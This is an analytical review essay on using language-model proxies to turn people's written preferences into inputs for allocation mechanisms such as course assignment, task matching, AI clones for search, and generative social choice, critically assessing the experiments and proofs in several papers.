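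The system then adjusts the networks to fit the proxy's answer. It turns their predicted values into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of choices between pairs:

P(student prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(A) − v(B)))

Here v(A) is the network's value for schedule A. The probability is 50 percent if the two values are equal, 73 percent if A's is higher by 1, and 95 percent if A's is higher by 3.

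Training reduces a number called the loss, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the answer that the proxy chose. If p is that probability, the ordinary loss is −ln p. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few wrong answers that the network thought very unlikely can pull it a long way off course. The proxy gives many wrong answers, so the system uses a different loss, which Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) proposed in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* for image classifiers that learn from mislabelled pictures:

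loss = (1 − p^q) / q

The setting q must be above 0 and at most 1. As q approaches zero the formula becomes the ordinary loss, and larger values of q give unexpected answers less weight. The researchers searched for the best settings and arrived at q = 0.3. At that value, an answer the network gave a 5 percent probability has 41 percent of the influence it would have under the ordinary loss, and an answer it gave a 60 percent probability has 86 percent.

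The drawback of this protection is that the formula cannot distinguish the proxy's mistakes from correct answers that contradict the networks' predictions. The networks start from a form with many errors, so some of the answers that most contradict their predictions are correct, and the networks could learn the most from those.

After about 300 queries, the trained model takes the place of the student's form in the A-CEEI calculation.

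### Gains in simulation

The experiments used students generated by Soumalias and colleagues' simulator. A language model turned each student's true numerical preferences into a description. Both this model and the proxy were normally Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The researchers set no limit on seats, so each student received the five courses that her trained model valued most.

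When the proxy answered 300 comparison queries, the average student's schedule was worth 19.3 percent more to her than the one she would have received from the form alone. The paper reports a 14.2 percent gain when students answer 20 comparisons themselves. The 95 percent confidence interval for the proxy's gain runs from about 13 to 26 percent, so the proxy may be no better than the students' own 20 answers. Its more certain advantage is that the student has to write only one description.

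The proxy also made more students worse off. In 26 percent of cases, the student got a worse schedule than the form alone produced. In one of Soumalias and colleagues' tests, only 8 percent of students were worse off after answering 20 queries themselves. The two figures are not strictly comparable because that test had limited seats. For a student deciding whether to use a proxy, the chance of a worse schedule matters as well as the average gain.

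The gain depended heavily on design details. Without the template, the proxy's accuracy fell from 72 to 60 percent and the gain fell to 3.3 percent, which could be due to chance. With the ordinary loss, the gain was 8.3 percent, even though the researchers spent equal computing time tuning both versions. Other ways of choosing queries gave gains of 10 to 11 percent, and none did noticeably better than choosing at random. The choice of language model mattered less. With ChatGPT as the proxy, the gain was 21 to 22 percent.

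The 19.3 percent gain may be partly luck. When the researchers scaled down the settings for the simulated students' errors on the form by 10 percent, the gain was only 6.1 percent, and when they scaled them up by 10 percent, it was 13.1 percent. The gain should rise steadily with the size of the errors, because there is more to correct. The researchers had tuned the system for the standard error level, which could explain some of this, and the tests at other levels had only 50 runs each. With the error settings halved, the gain was 3.9 percent and not statistically significant, so a school whose students fill in the form carefully might see little benefit.

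The models ranked schedules rather poorly even after training. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, rose from 0.27 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. A score of 0.39 means the model puts about 69 percent of pairs in the right order. Students could still gain because each receives only one schedule, so errors in ranking thousands of others need not harm them.

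### How accurate the proxy must be

The paper proves a result that seems to require very little accuracy from the proxy. If the proxy is right more than half the time, the student's true valuation minimises the loss on the proxy's answers, meaning that no other valuation fits those answers better, despite their errors.

The paper's tests show that this is not enough for the student to benefit. The researchers replaced the language model with a program that gave the correct answer with a fixed probability, so that its errors were random and independent. The table compares these results with those of the Llama proxy, including tests with shorter descriptions, and shows gains and losses relative to the form alone.

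| Source of the answers | Accuracy (%) | Change in schedule value (%) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 70 | +26.5 | ±1.8 |
| Random errors | 65 | +18.0 | ±1.9 |
| Random errors | 60 | +4.3 | ±1.8 |
| Random errors | 55 | −14.2 | ±1.7 |
| Proxy, full description | 72.3 | +19.3 | ±6.5 |
| Proxy, about 180 words | 71.7 | +10.4 | ±8.5 |
| Proxy, about 80 words | 68.0 | +6.5 | ±8.3 |
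| Proxy, full description, no template | 59.6 | +3.3 | ±6.7 |

When the answers are 60 percent accurate, most of the gain from using them is lost. At 55 percent, students are 14.2 percent worse off than if the system had ignored the answers. Linear interpolation between these two results puts the break-even point at about 59 percent. The researchers kept the settings they had tuned for more accurate answers, so more cautious training might have reduced the loss.

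The break-even point is above 50 percent because the networks have already learned from the form, and a wrong answer can overwrite a value that the student reported correctly. To help, the proxy has to be right more often than the networks would be about the same pairs. In Soumalias and colleagues' version, the network correctly predicted about 50 to 60 percent of answers to the selected queries. That version selects its queries differently, but its figure is roughly in line with a break-even point of 59 percent.

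The proof also concerns the best-fitting valuation, which 300 answers may be too few to find. Suppose nine of the 300 queries depend on whether the student prefers Negotiation to Statistics, and training works like a majority vote. If the proxy's errors are independent and it is right 72 percent of the time, the majority is right 92 percent of the time. At 55 percent accuracy, the majority is right only 62 percent of the time, and reaching 92 percent would take about 200 queries on this one comparison. The system has to learn the values of 25 courses and the interactions between them from 300 answers in total. It then picks the schedule with the highest predicted value out of 53,130, and errors will often have inflated that value.

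The proof also does not apply to the loss used in the experiments. It requires a symmetric loss, one where the losses for the two possible answers always add up to the same number, and it cites Zhang and Sabuncu for this property. But they show that the loss is symmetric only when q = 1. With q = 0.3, the sum is 1.25 when the network is undecided and approaches 3.33 when the network is certain.

For smaller values of q, Zhang and Sabuncu prove only an upper limit on the harm from wrong answers, and the limit is very loose here. If 28 percent of the answers are wrong, the network that best fits them could have an average loss on the true answers up to 1.32 above the lowest possible. A network that gave every answer a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of only 0.63, so the limit does not rule out a network that does worse than guessing.

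Setting q to 1 would restore the symmetry but make training much harder. When Zhang and Sabuncu trained an image classifier this way on correctly labelled pictures in 100 categories, its accuracy never got above 38.3 percent in 2,000 passes through the data. With the ordinary loss, a classifier reached 39.9 percent after seven passes.

### Errors that repeat

The theory behind the proof also assumes that the proxy is equally likely to be wrong about every pair. Having only two possible answers does not guarantee this, although the paper argues that it does. A proxy can be right about 72 percent of pairs overall and still be wrong nearly every time about one kind of choice.

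Suppose the student writes that she wants "something practical", meaning Negotiation, and the proxy takes this to mean Statistics. It will give the wrong answer whenever a query depends on those two courses. If one query in ten does, and the proxy gets all the others right, its accuracy is 90 percent, but the student still gets Finance and Statistics, worth 125 to her, instead of the schedule worth 135. More queries would only reinforce the networks' mistake, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out. The habit of counting which schedule leads on more points could do similar damage, because it would fail whenever a student's liking for one course outweighed several minor drawbacks.

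The results in the table suggest that the language model makes errors of this kind. With descriptions of about 80 words, it was right 68 percent of the time and the gain was 6.5 percent, while random errors at 65 percent accuracy allowed a gain of 18 percent. The 180-word descriptions also led to a much smaller gain than random errors at a slightly lower accuracy. These differences suggest that many of the model's errors point in the same direction. Otherwise, one would expect its errors to reduce the gain less than random ones, since it probably makes more of them when two schedules are nearly equal. The evidence is indirect, though, because the paper does not break down the errors by type of choice.

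A school testing a proxy should therefore look at more than its overall match rate. It could check whether the proxy repeatedly gets the same course or kind of trade-off wrong, and let the student correct that error directly.

### Simulated students with perfect recall

Probably the biggest reason to doubt the 19.3 percent gain is that the simulated students forget things only when they fill in the form, where they leave out about half of their course values and make errors in the rest. The language model that writes their descriptions receives their true preferences, with all 25 courses in order of value and every group of complements and substitutes. Its instructions for describing these groups include "leave nothing out". A real student who forgets half of her courses on the form would probably forget many of them in her description too. Part of the measured gain may come from information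 that a real student would not supply.

The shorter descriptions test this only in part, because they draw on the same complete information. One of about 80 words still sorts 24 of the 25 courses into levels of interest. The descriptions also don't read much like a student's writing. They refer to courses by number, and one includes a worry about the "financial burden" of the courses, apparently because the language model mistook the fake-money budget for real money.

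In another respect the simulation may underestimate the proxy, because its students have few preferences that the form cannot record, as the 98.8 percent result for error-free forms showed. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether free text helps students whose wishes do not fit the form, which is one of the main arguments for using free text.

Unlimited seats also make the test easier. When seats are scarce, many students cannot have their favourite schedule, so the system must also identify which affordable alternative each student likes best. Reporting one student's preferences more accurately can take a seat from another student, which makes the average gain harder to predict from tests on one student at a time. The proxies' errors would also affect the prices that everyone faces, especially if all the proxies used the same language model and made the same errors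 about the same courses.

The models are now old. The researchers also tried OpenAI's o1, a more advanced model from 2024. Its accuracy was above 80 percent, but they stopped the test because it was too expensive. Each student's 300 queries required about 100,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) and nearly as many of output. For a school of Wharton's size, that comes to about 170 million tokens of each. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes in reading a description and weighing what it says, but they would still have to guess about anything the student left out.

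The paper says that any such mechanism would need careful study before a school used it, but no trial of this design with real students appears to have followed. Soumalias and colleagues suggest a simple test for their own version that would also suit the proxy. After the assignment, the school would show each student the schedule she received and the one Course Match would have given her from the form alone, and ask which she prefers.

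## Tests with real people: free text, utilities and their own choices

The simulated students in the course-assignment experiments recalled their tastes perfectly. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested a proxy on descriptions by 781 real people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants for surveys and experiments.

Each participant described the tasks they like, ranked 50 tasks, and picked one to apply for. A language model turned the descriptions into numerical values, and the researchers simulated markets in which 50 people competed for the 50 tasks, one per person. Two days later, 704 participants returned and chose among the tasks that three mechanisms had assigned to them.

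### What numbers add to rankings

One of the mechanisms was random serial dictatorship, in which participants take turns in a random order and each gets their favourite remaining item. It needs only a ranking from each person. It is also strategyproof, because a person's ranking is used only to choose the best remaining item for them when their turn comes.

Another was a mechanism that the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 1979, in which people buy chances of receiving items. Everyone gets the same budget of fake money, much as in Course Match. Each item has a price, and half the price buys a 50 percent chance of receiving it. Each person's chances must add up to 100 percent. A computer searches for prices at which the chances people buy for each item also add up to 100 percent. A lottery then assigns each person one item, using the chances they bought.

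To shop this way, a person has to weigh a chance of their favourite item against the certainty of something they like less. A ranking doesn't show how they would choose, so the mechanism needs a utility for each item, a number that measures how much the person wants it. On the usual scale, the favourite has a utility of 1 and the least liked item has 0. An item has a utility of 0.2 if the person would be equally happy with it or with a lottery that offers a 20 percent chance of the favourite and an 80 percent chance of the least liked item.

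Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay are competing for a puzzle, a survey and a diary task. All three rank the tasks in that order, but only Fay likes the survey nearly as much as the puzzle.

| | Dana | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the puzzle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of the survey | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Utility of the diary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average result, random serial dictatorship | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
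| Average result, Hylland-Zeckhauser | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hylland-Zeckhauser, if a proxy reports 0.8 for Dana's survey | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Random serial dictatorship gives Dana, Eli and Fay each a one-in-three chance of each task. Under Hylland-Zeckhauser, suppose everyone has 100 points and the puzzle costs 200, the survey 100 and the diary nothing. Dana and Eli each buy a 50 percent chance of the puzzle and take the diary otherwise. Fay buys the survey outright. All three do better on average than under random serial dictatorship. Rankings alone could not have produced this result, because the three rankings are identical.

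*Cardinal-Utility Matching Markets* (2024) describes a case in which using numerical utilities makes every participant better off by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the market's size.

Better results come at the price of honesty. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists Hylland-Zeckhauser as efficient before the lottery takes place, meaning that no other set of chances would help one person without hurting another, but not as strategyproof. In the example, Fay could claim that the survey is worth only 0.4 to her. The old prices would no longer balance, since at those prices she would appear to want the puzzle too. The prices that do balance are 250, 50 and 0. Fay would get a 25 percent chance of the puzzle and a 75 percent chance of the survey, which is worth 0.85 to her, and Dana and Eli would drop to 0.4 each. (Those prices would also balance with honest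 reports. The table uses the ones with the higher total.)

A proxy can do similar damage by accident. Suppose it ranks Dana's tasks correctly but gives the survey a utility of 0.8 instead of 0.2. The puzzle then costs about 167 points and the survey about 133. The proxy buys Dana a 20 percent chance of the puzzle and a 50 percent chance of the survey. Her expected utility is 0.3, less than she would get from the random order, where the mistake would have made no difference. Fay also loses, because Dana now competes with her for the survey. Whether a proxy should supply utilities therefore depends on how accurate they are.

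### From a paragraph to a utility

Participants in Rusak and colleagues' experiment wrote their descriptions as guidance for a friend who would pick Prolific tasks for them. They could earn a bonus if the description matched the ranking they submitted afterwards. One participant ruled out tasks that needed a microphone or webcam. Another wanted to avoid tasks about animals, after an earlier task had shown upsetting material without warning. Unlike a ranking of 50 tasks, remarks like these also apply to tasks that are not yet on the list.

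The model then assigned each task a utility. The top of the scale was the task that the participant had ranked first, and the bottom was the task that the model thought fitted the description worst. For each of the other tasks, the model considered a lottery between the top and bottom tasks, and estimated the chance of the top task that would make the participant indifferent between the lottery and the task being valued. It handled the tasks in batches of six because it sometimes returned the wrong number of answers for longer lists.

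So the proxy used both the text and the participant's favourite out of 50, which the participant could find only by looking through the list. In a market with thousands of openings, the proxy would need another way to get that reference point.

The proxy's rankings agreed with the participants' own far better than random ones would have. Their absolute accuracy is hard to judge because the participants had not finished sorting their lists. The 50 tasks appeared in random order, and putting 50 shuffled items into a specific order takes about 39 moves on average. The participants' final lists were only about 19 moves away from the starting order. Most people moved their favourites to the top, sometimes moved a few disliked tasks to the bottom, and left the middle mostly as it was. Teams of MBA students who ranked 31 projects for a semester-long course had real stakes and days to decide, but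 they also left their lists partly unsorted, to a lesser extent.

Agreement was higher for participants who had moved more tasks around. Rusak and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparison understates the proxy's accuracy, since the more careful lists are the better benchmark. That is plausible, but people who sort more carefully may also write better descriptions, so the correlation doesn't show that the proxy was right about the people who had hardly moved any tasks.

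*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, Strange Loop Canon's essay on markets with AI agents, describes newer work by the same three researchers, in which people ranked between 10 and 100 options. As the list grew, their effort levelled off and their choices became less stable. A description takes the same time to write however many options the proxy evaluates, so its advantage over ranking should increase with the length of the list.

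Some uses of a description don't need utilities. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) proposes two ways of finding the single best item for a person who has described their priorities. In one, a language model writes and revises a utility function, and in the other, it compares items in a tournament. Both did at least as well as the baselines. But a tournament only picks a winner, and Hylland-Zeckhauser also needs a measure of how much less the person values the other items.

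### Which tasks people chose

Because the rankings were a poor benchmark, the researchers asked participants to judge the results directly. They built two markets for each person. The congested one contained the 49 people whose rankings were most like that person's, with extra weight on the top of the list, which meant that many of them wanted the same tasks. The uncongested one contained the 49 people whose rankings differed most.

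Random serial dictatorship used the participants' own lists, and Hylland-Zeckhauser used the proxy's utilities. The third mechanism imitated a job application. Each participant had picked one task, knowing that if several people picked the same one, a random draw would give it to one of them and the others would get nothing. Only 23 percent applied for their top-ranked task, although 70 percent applied for one in their top ten, so many seem to have considered the competition.

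When participants returned, each saw the results from one of their two markets, in random order and with no indication of which mechanism had produced each task. In uncongested markets, about 45 percent chose the task from the application game and about 35 percent chose the one from random serial dictatorship, which leaves roughly 20 percent for the proxy's task. In congested markets, the game's share fell to about 30 percent and random serial dictatorship's task was chosen most often. The proxy's share rose to second place, so it must have been below 35 percent.

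The paper's abstract reports that under high congestion, when many people wanted the same tasks, participants preferred the matches based on the language model to simpler alternatives. The results support only the weaker claim that participants liked these matches, which required a paragraph of text and a fairly complicated mechanism, about as much as those from simpler methods. When few people wanted the same tasks, the proxy's matches were the least popular.

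Even this comparison does not isolate the proxy's effect, because each mechanism used a different source of preferences. If people disliked a task from Hylland-Zeckhauser, the utilities may have been wrong, or they may have been unlucky in the lottery. Also running random serial dictatorship on the proxy's rankings would have isolated the effect, because only who ranked the tasks would have differed from the existing version.

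The comparison also favors the application game. In the simulations, the game often left people without a task, and participants who got nothing from it chose between the other two. The choices therefore reflect how much participants liked the game's task when they got one, but not the risk of getting none.

Hylland-Zeckhauser did much better than the other mechanisms in congested markets when measured by the proxy's utilities. This comparison is partly circular, because the mechanism had used the same utilities to make the assignment. Rusak and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the utilities agreed closely with participants' top-ranked tasks. That agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the model had been given the first task on each participant's list.

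The test was also an easy one for people's own rankings, because most participants could choose from the top of their lists, which they had sorted with some care. In uncongested markets, 63 percent had their top-ranked task among the options they saw. Even in congested markets, 67 percent saw at least one task from their top ten. The researchers expect a proxy to help most when people have to settle for something in the middle of their list, and few participants had to.

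### Past choices or a written prompt

A person can also inform a proxy by making choices and letting it infer the pattern. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared this approach with written instructions. Their 267 participants each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, all with money prizes. While they could still see those choices, they wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Later they made 13 new choices of a similar kind, without knowing that the researchers would use these to check the agents. A participant's bonus could depend on an agent's choices, so everyone had a reason to write a useful prompt.

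The agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. One received the participant's past choices, and another received only the prompt. Ellis and Huang also tested the model's predictions with less information or with a prompt it had written itself. They then fitted a standard economic model of risk-taking to the same 13 choices.

| Information about the participant | Match rate on the new choices (%) |
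|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| Two easy past choices | 68 |
| The participant's own prompt | 71 |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73 |
| All 13 past choices | 74 |
| The economic model, fitted to the 13 choices | 75 |

The gap between 74 and 71 percent is statistically significant but small. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65 percent of the time (first row of the table), so the prompt added 6 percentage points to that baseline and the choices added 9.

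Two past choices were enough to raise the agent's match rate to that of the prompt, provided that they were between closely matched lotteries or came from a set designed to reveal unusual attitudes to risk. The agent learned little from pairs in which one lottery was clearly better, because nearly everyone makes the same choice. For anyone designing a proxy, the most useful result of the experiment is probably that two choices can be enough, because answering two well-chosen questions takes less effort than writing a paragraph.

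Claude's prompts show that the weakness lay in what people wrote, not in the use of text. Claude was given the same 13 choices and the same instructions as the participant. Its prompts averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for the participants'. The words "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's prompts, while participants were much more likely to write "highest" and "chance". Someone who writes that they go for the highest prize gives no guidance for a pair where the higher prize is also much less likely. A prompt that states how much average payoff the person will give up for safety can guide the choice in many more pairs.

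Ellis and Huang conclude that people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. As further evidence, they found that the agents' predictions agreed more often when a participant's prompt was closer in meaning to Claude's, although similarity explained only about 2 percent of the variation. But when they repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote gave a match rate of 71 percent, no better than the participants' own. With Claude's prompts, GPT-5.4 reached 74 percent. An AI can write such a prompt only after the person has made the choices, so it doesn't spare them any questions, but the prompt might still be useful as a summary that the person can read and correct.

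Results differed widely between people. Past choices gave the better match rate for 46 percent of participants and the prompt for 28 percent, with the rest tied. Past choices had the largest advantage among people whose choices do not fit expected utility theory. For example, someone might take a guaranteed prize over an 80 percent chance of a bigger one, but then prefer a 20 percent chance of the bigger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The second pair only cuts both odds to a quarter, so under the theory the preference should not change. Among participants who showed no such reversals, the gap between the two agents was only about 1 percentage point. Each reversal lowered the match rate by about 4 points for the prompt and less than 3 for past choices.

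Each participant chose between an agent based on their choices and one based on their prompt. When one agent was more accurate, 56 percent of participants picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. 82 percent chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but these expectations were often wrong. A system that offers people a choice of proxies should therefore not treat their decision as evidence that the proxy is accurate.

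A proxy given both kinds of input needs a way to resolve conflicts between them, which arose in about a quarter of cases. Claude followed the written prompt in 67 percent of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49 percent. Two people with identical inputs could therefore get different decisions if their proxies use different models.

The experiment involved no allocation mechanism, so nobody competed for anything and a wrong prediction could harm only the person it concerned. The new lottery pairs also closely resembled the old ones, and two were old pairs with the prizes multiplied by ten. This similarity probably favours past choices over prompts. A student may never have chosen between schedules like next term's, but the worker's statement that they won't use a microphone applies to any future task.

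### Searching with imperfect copies

A proxy with a match rate of 71 percent may still be useful if it can examine far more options than a person could. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, uses a mathematical model to study the limits of that advantage. Her main example is dating, and she also applies the model to hiring and to finding a home or a therapist.

The model represents each person as a point in a space with k dimensions, one for each personality attribute. The searcher is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, and everyone else is spread evenly through it. The searcher wants the closest possible match. An AI clone is a copy of a person with random noise added to every attribute.

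The searcher can meet m people and choose the closest. Alternatively, a platform can compare the searcher's clone with the clones of n other people and pick the person whose clone is closest. The searcher's satisfaction depends on the true distance between the two people, not between their clones.

With a single attribute, the closest of m people is at an average distance of 1/(m + 1), which approaches zero as m grows. The platform cannot get arbitrarily close, even with an unlimited number of clones. At best, it finds a clone identical to the searcher's, but the two people will still differ because of the noise in their clones. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, that difference averages about 0.056, and meeting 17 people gives a slightly closer match on average. Liang proves that for any number of attributes and any amount of noise, meeting some finite number of people gives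 a better match than an unlimited search by clones.

Her more surprising theorem is that when the number of attributes is large enough, two meetings are sufficient. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so almost everybody is almost as far away as possible. The average distance to a random person and to the closer of two people are

one person: k / (k + 1)

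two people: k / (k + 1) − k / ((2k + 1)(k + 1))

The second meeting therefore brings the match closer by roughly 1/(2k). This gain is tiny when k is large, but Liang shows that the platform's improvement over a random match shrinks even faster. With so many noisy attributes, the fact that two clones coincide is almost no evidence of how close the people are.

She estimated the distances by simulation, with 10,000 clones and a noise variance of 0.05 on each attribute.

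| Attributes | Random person | Closer of two people met | Best of 10,000 clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.3346 | 0.0551 |
| 10 | 0.9091 | 0.8675 | 0.3664 |
| 50 | 0.9804 | 0.9709 | 0.9126 |
| 100 | 0.9901 | 0.9849 | 0.9818 |
| 150 | 0.9934 | 0.9902 | 0.9903 |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9985 | 0.9990 |

Meetings start to do better than clones at about 150 attributes. By then the choice of method hardly matters, since even a random person is only 0.003 further away than the better of two. The clones do much better with ten attributes or fewer, where the choice makes a real difference.

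The theorem also depends on how large the noise is relative to the differences between people. The ball keeps its radius as attributes are added, so people differ less on each one. With k attributes, the variance between people on a single attribute is 1/(k + 2), while the noise variance stays at 0.05. The variance between people is 0.083 with 10 attributes and below 0.007 with 150. At 150, the noise variance is more than seven times as large, so the clones in the bottom rows of the table barely resemble the people they are meant to copy.

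Suppose instead that the noise shrank in step with the differences between people and always had one-eighth of their variance. With many attributes, a person whose clone exactly matched the searcher's would be at a distance of about 0.5, while the closer of two people would be at nearly 1. An unlimited search by clones would then do better, and the theorem would fail. But the pool would have to grow exponentially with the number of attributes to contain such an exact match. With 150 attributes and 10,000 people, even noiseless clones could only reduce the average distance to about 0.94. Much of the difficulty comes from looking for someone who is similar in 150 independent ways, whether people or their clones do the searching.

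Liang says that the result matters less if a few attributes decide compatibility or predict the others. She cites studies of couples which suggest that compatibility cannot be simplified this way. In many allocation problems, though, a few attributes probably are enough. The Prolific tasks differed in pay, length and type of work, and people care about a limited number of features in a timetable or an espresso machine. The proxy can also read those features from a catalogue, so only its information about the buyer is noisy.

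Other assumptions favour meetings. A person in the model judges every match perfectly after one encounter, which is hard to believe. Liang also assumes that people must choose between clones and meetings, although the obvious plan is to let the clones draw up a shortlist and then meet the people on it. She conjectures that the shortlist would be little better than a random selection when there are very many attributes, but the table suggests it would help a great deal when there are ten.

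The model favours the clones by including only one searcher. Strange Loop Canon simulated a marketplace for services in which customers had six attributes, a number at which Liang's clones do well. Using a language model to read customers' descriptions improved the matches. But when every customer had an agent that contacted providers, the providers received five times as many requests and their response rate fell from 48 to 2 percent.

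Liang's last result concerns people whose clones differ in accuracy. Half of the candidates have supplied plenty of personal data and have accurate clones, while the other half have noisier ones. The two groups are otherwise identical, but the platform picks the data-rich more often because an accurate clone is more likely to coincide with the searcher's. If the noise variance is 0.05 for the searcher and the data-rich and 0.2 for the data-poor, her formula implies that the data-rich get 53 percent of matches when there are two attributes and 91 percent when there are ten. Searchers benefit, because a data-rich match is on average truly closer to them. But people whom the system describes badly are picked less often, and this happens at the same numbers of attributes at which clones are useful.

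### What a match rate leaves out

A match rate treats the person's own choice as the correct answer, although 17 of Budish and Kessler's 115 students contradicted themselves on the repeated question. If the students slipped at random and equally often each time, about 8 percent of their answers were slips. A proxy that knew their preferences perfectly would then have matched about 92 percent of their answers. Ellis and Huang did not ask any question twice, so nobody knows how far above 74 percent a perfect proxy would have scored in their study. The economic model's 75 percent might mean that the remaining mismatches were mostly noise, or that both methods missed the same things.

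It is also debatable whether a proxy should copy every choice. Some people who reversed their preference when the odds changed might call the reversal a mistake if shown it, and their prompt may describe how they would like to choose. The match rate counts such a prompt as wrong.

A match rate also ignores how much harm an error does. If a person finds two tasks almost equally good, a wrong prediction does them little harm, but it lowers the match rate as much as a serious error. Conversely, the proxy that gave Dana's survey a utility of 0.8 would have a match rate of 100 percent on her choices between two of the tasks, but would still leave her worse off than a random order would. A test for a mechanism that uses utilities therefore has to include choices between lotteries, or compare the final assignments, as Rusak and colleagues did.

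Finally, the right answer may not be in the description. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The traveller hadn't mentioned layovers. A proxy may guess correctly in such a case, but its match rate doesn't show whether it had grounds for the guess.

The alternative is to ask, but only if the answer could change the outcome. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested this judgement with 4,320 artificial tasks, including allocating objects and matching two groups of people. In one type of task, they hid one comparison from a participant's ranking. The model should act if the same assignment is acceptable whichever way the comparison goes, and otherwise ask about that comparison. In other tasks, the request is impossible to meet, and the model should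 propose the smallest permitted change to the request's conditions.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, made the right decision in 92.6 percent of tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it already had enough information to act. The instructions were part of the problem. Li and colleagues also tested the model on pairs of similar tasks, where only one task in each pair called for a question or a change. When they specified what an answer had to contain, the model got both decisions right in 98.3 percent of pairs, up from 76.7 percent.

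This task would be harder for a proxy in a real market. Li and colleagues' model was given everything except one comparison. Suppose Dana has written only that she likes puzzles best. Under random serial dictatorship, her preference between surveys and diaries matters only if somebody takes the puzzle before her turn, and her proxy has to submit her ranking before it is clear whether that will happen. A paragraph about 50 tasks leaves hundreds of such comparisons open, including some on which the person has no preference.

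## Choosing a representative set of statements from people's opinions

In auctions, course assignment and task markets, people know the options before they say what they want. Some public decisions start without a list of options. A city that asks its residents what it should change may get a different answer from each of them, and they can't vote on a proposal until someone writes it. On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The platform then highlights some statements as representative, but it can choose only from those that participants wrote.

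In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues propose that a language model write the statements. Participants describe their views in ordinary language, and the process produces a slate, a short list of statements that should reflect both the range of views and how common each view is. The title refers to social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

### Judging statements and writing them

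The process uses the language model for two tasks. In one, called a discriminative query, the model acts as a participant's proxy and predicts how well a statement captures that person's view. It gives this prediction as a number, the participant's utility for the statement, and can do so even if the person has never seen the statement.

In a generative query, the model writes a statement for a group. The query names the group, S, and a number, r. If uᵢ(α) is participant i's utility for statement α, the ideal answer is

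Gen(S, r) = the statement α for which the r-th highest uᵢ(α) in S is as large as possible

If r is 1, the statement has to suit only one person. If r is the size of the group, it has to suit the least satisfied member as well as possible, so the best statement is usually a compromise.

Suppose a town asks ten residents what to do with an empty lot and wants to publish two statements. Five residents want a park. Gita wants one too, but she sometimes needs somewhere to leave her car. The other four are drivers who want a car park. Here is how they would rate three of the many possible statements, on a scale from 0 to 6.

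| Statement | Five park supporters | Gita | Four drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a park | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Build a car park | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Build a small car park with trees around it | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each of the two statements should represent five people, so r is 5. In the first round, the generative query covers all ten residents. The fifth-highest rating is 6 for the park, 1 for the car park and 3 for the small car park, so the park goes on the slate. The process then uses discriminative queries to find the five residents who rate the park highest, matches them to that statement and sets them aside.

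The second round covers only Gita and the four drivers. With five people left, the fifth-highest rating is the lowest one. It is 0 for the park, 1 for the car park and 3 for the small car park, so the small car park becomes the second statement. A longer slate would take more such rounds.

### Who has a claim to a statement

The process is meant to satisfy a form of justified representation, a condition from the theory of committee elections. The original condition applies when each person either approves of an option or doesn't. If n people choose k options, and a group of at least n/k people all approve of the same option, then at least one member of the group must approve of a winning option. For example, if ten people choose two statements and five of them approve of the same statement, at least one of those five must approve of a chosen statement.

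Fish and colleagues adapt this to ratings and call their version balanced justified representation. It requires that participants can be matched to the statements on the slate, in equal groups give or take one person, so that no coalition can justifiably complain. A coalition can do so if it has at least n/k members, they would all rate the same possible statement at some level θ or higher, and each rates their own match below θ.

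The town's slate passes. The four drivers would prefer the full car park, but they are one short of the five they need, and Gita prefers the statement she has. A slate of two car-park statements would fail, because all six people who want a park would have a complaint. Two park statements would pass even if the drivers rated both at 0, because the condition does not protect a group of four. The drivers did better under the process only because its second query had to suit everyone who was left.

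To see why the process always satisfies the condition, suppose five residents would all rate some statement at θ or higher. At the start of the first round in which the process sets any of them aside, all five are still available, so the model could return that statement, whose fifth-highest rating is at least θ. The statement it does return has a fifth-highest rating at least as high, so everyone set aside in that round, including at least one of the five, rates it at θ or higher.

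This guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, but it assumes perfect answers to both kinds of query. That assumption is more doubtful for the generative query. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) criticises the method for asking a model to maximise an objective and assuming that the response does so. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, call such queries much harder to implement than their own, which only draw random statements from a fixed source. However, their method does not replace this one, because it looks for a single statement that no sizeable group would veto.

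Even perfect answers may not guarantee representation if the model can consider only some of the participants at a time. With 100 participants and five statements, no process can guarantee it using generative queries that cover at most 16 people each. Queries about 20 people are enough in principle, but the process might have to try an exponential number of groups. Fish and colleagues reach these results with contrived cases in which every small group has a statement that only its members like.

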